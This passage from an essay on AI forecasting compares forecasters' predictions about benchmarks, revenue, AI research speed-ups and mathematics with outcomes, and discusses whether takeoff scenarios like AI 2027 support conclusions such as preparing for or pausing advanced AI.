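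| Americans who call computers and technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, but their revenue forecast was only half the actual figure. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65 percent for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent each time, although three questions are too few to judge anyone by.

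The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with events. He had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel made. AI passed that score a year early and reached 94 percent by September 2026. Most panellists expected AI's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, despite their outstanding records in other subjects.

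Todd blames his own misses on two mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but nobody knew if the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the benchmark scores. Steady progress tends to multiply low scores, so a model that has gone from 2 to 4 percent may go from 10 to 20 percent in a similar time, but he had been expecting something more like 12 percent. He could have avoided both mistakes without knowing how AI would improve, as long as he knew which trend to extend.

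The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, which would be about 28 years early, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at only 7 percent.

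Forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when the end state will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that the end state is decades away. They differ over how much progress on benchmarks reveals about progress towards AI that can do everyone's work. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods and people learn about many kinds of work only by doing them.

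So far there is evidence for both sides. Todd says AI has had no large effect on employment or economic growth, as he and most other forecasters expected. But at the end of 2025 people were using AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks, more than the 4 percent most panellists had forecast, and revenue has grown faster than almost anyone predicted.

### Why this does not show that stories work better

AI 2027 did better than most of these numerical forecasts, and Todd calls it one of the most accurate. This doesn't show that writing out the route helped. People mostly write takeoff stories because they already expect a takeoff, and progress turned out to be fast. If AI had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters' numbers would have looked better than the stories.

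Two groups forecast AI scores on FrontierMath, and both gave only a number. AI Digest's forecasters predicted 40 percent by the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. LEAP's panellists had months more information and an extra year for the score to rise, but most of them predicted less than 32 percent. The difference probably came from who was forecasting, since half of AI Digest's forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

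In AI Digest's survey, people who expected advanced AI by 2030 forecast faster progress on the benchmarks than people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, though the group that expected it later did very slightly better.

The AI 2027 team has forecast AI's effect on research both as a story and as a numerical model. In the story, written in April 2025, AI was speeding up research considerably by late 2026. The team's model in August 2026 implied that the speed-up METR later estimated was very unlikely. The story was closer to METR's figure, but the team had set it in an unusually fast future, and a single surprise of this kind cannot show that stories are generally better than models. In March 2026, when AI's effect on research was far behind the scenario, the same comparison would have favoured lower numbers.

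Judging scenarios by the famous ones also introduces bias. People still read "What 2026 Looks Like" because so much of it came true, while an equally careful story from 2021 about chatbots failing to find customers would probably get little attention today. Nobody has run a fair test of scenario writing for AI takeoff forecasts, which would recruit forecasters with similar expectations, randomly assign half of them to write a scenario first, and then ask everyone the same questions.

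### Which conclusions need the whole chain

The value of a takeoff story depends on what a reader wants to conclude from it. Some conclusions survive a broken link and others do not:

| Conclusion | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Governments should prepare for AI that outperforms experts | The end state, by any route |
| Superintelligence will probably arrive in 2027 | Every link, and how long each one takes |
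| Faster research inside AI companies is an early warning | Automated research being the main route |
| The leading company can afford to stop for safety work | Its lead over competitors |
| Keeping model weights secret will hold other countries back | Open models staying far behind |

Events already count against the last two claims. The leading company is only slightly ahead of its competitors, and open models are close behind, but neither fact makes superintelligence less likely.

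People argue most about the second conclusion. Tadepalli mainly objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. In AI 2027, a superhuman AI researcher soon produces AI that is superhuman at everything. People who expect this to take much longer usually doubt that step in particular, because AI may need data from fields where it cannot practise quickly. Faster progress at Anthropic doesn't show that they are wrong.

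Suppose METR's report leads two forecasters to raise their estimates of the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 20 to 70 percent. If the first thinks such a researcher would have a 70 percent chance of producing top-expert-dominating AI by the end of the year, their estimate for the whole chain should rise from 14 to 49 percent. If the second gives that step a 10 percent chance, their estimate should rise from 2 to 7 percent. They agree about the evidence, and both multiply their estimates by 3.5, but only the first now thinks the end state is about as likely as not.

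Lifland and his co-authors want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They call this urgent because they expect the whole chain to be complete so soon. Someone who expects the same end state in twenty years could also support an agreement, but would have much longer to negotiate it. A person can therefore argue for preparing without accepting AI 2027's route. To argue for stopping this year, they need to defend either the early links and their dates, or the claim that the harm would be so severe that even a 7 percent chance is too high.
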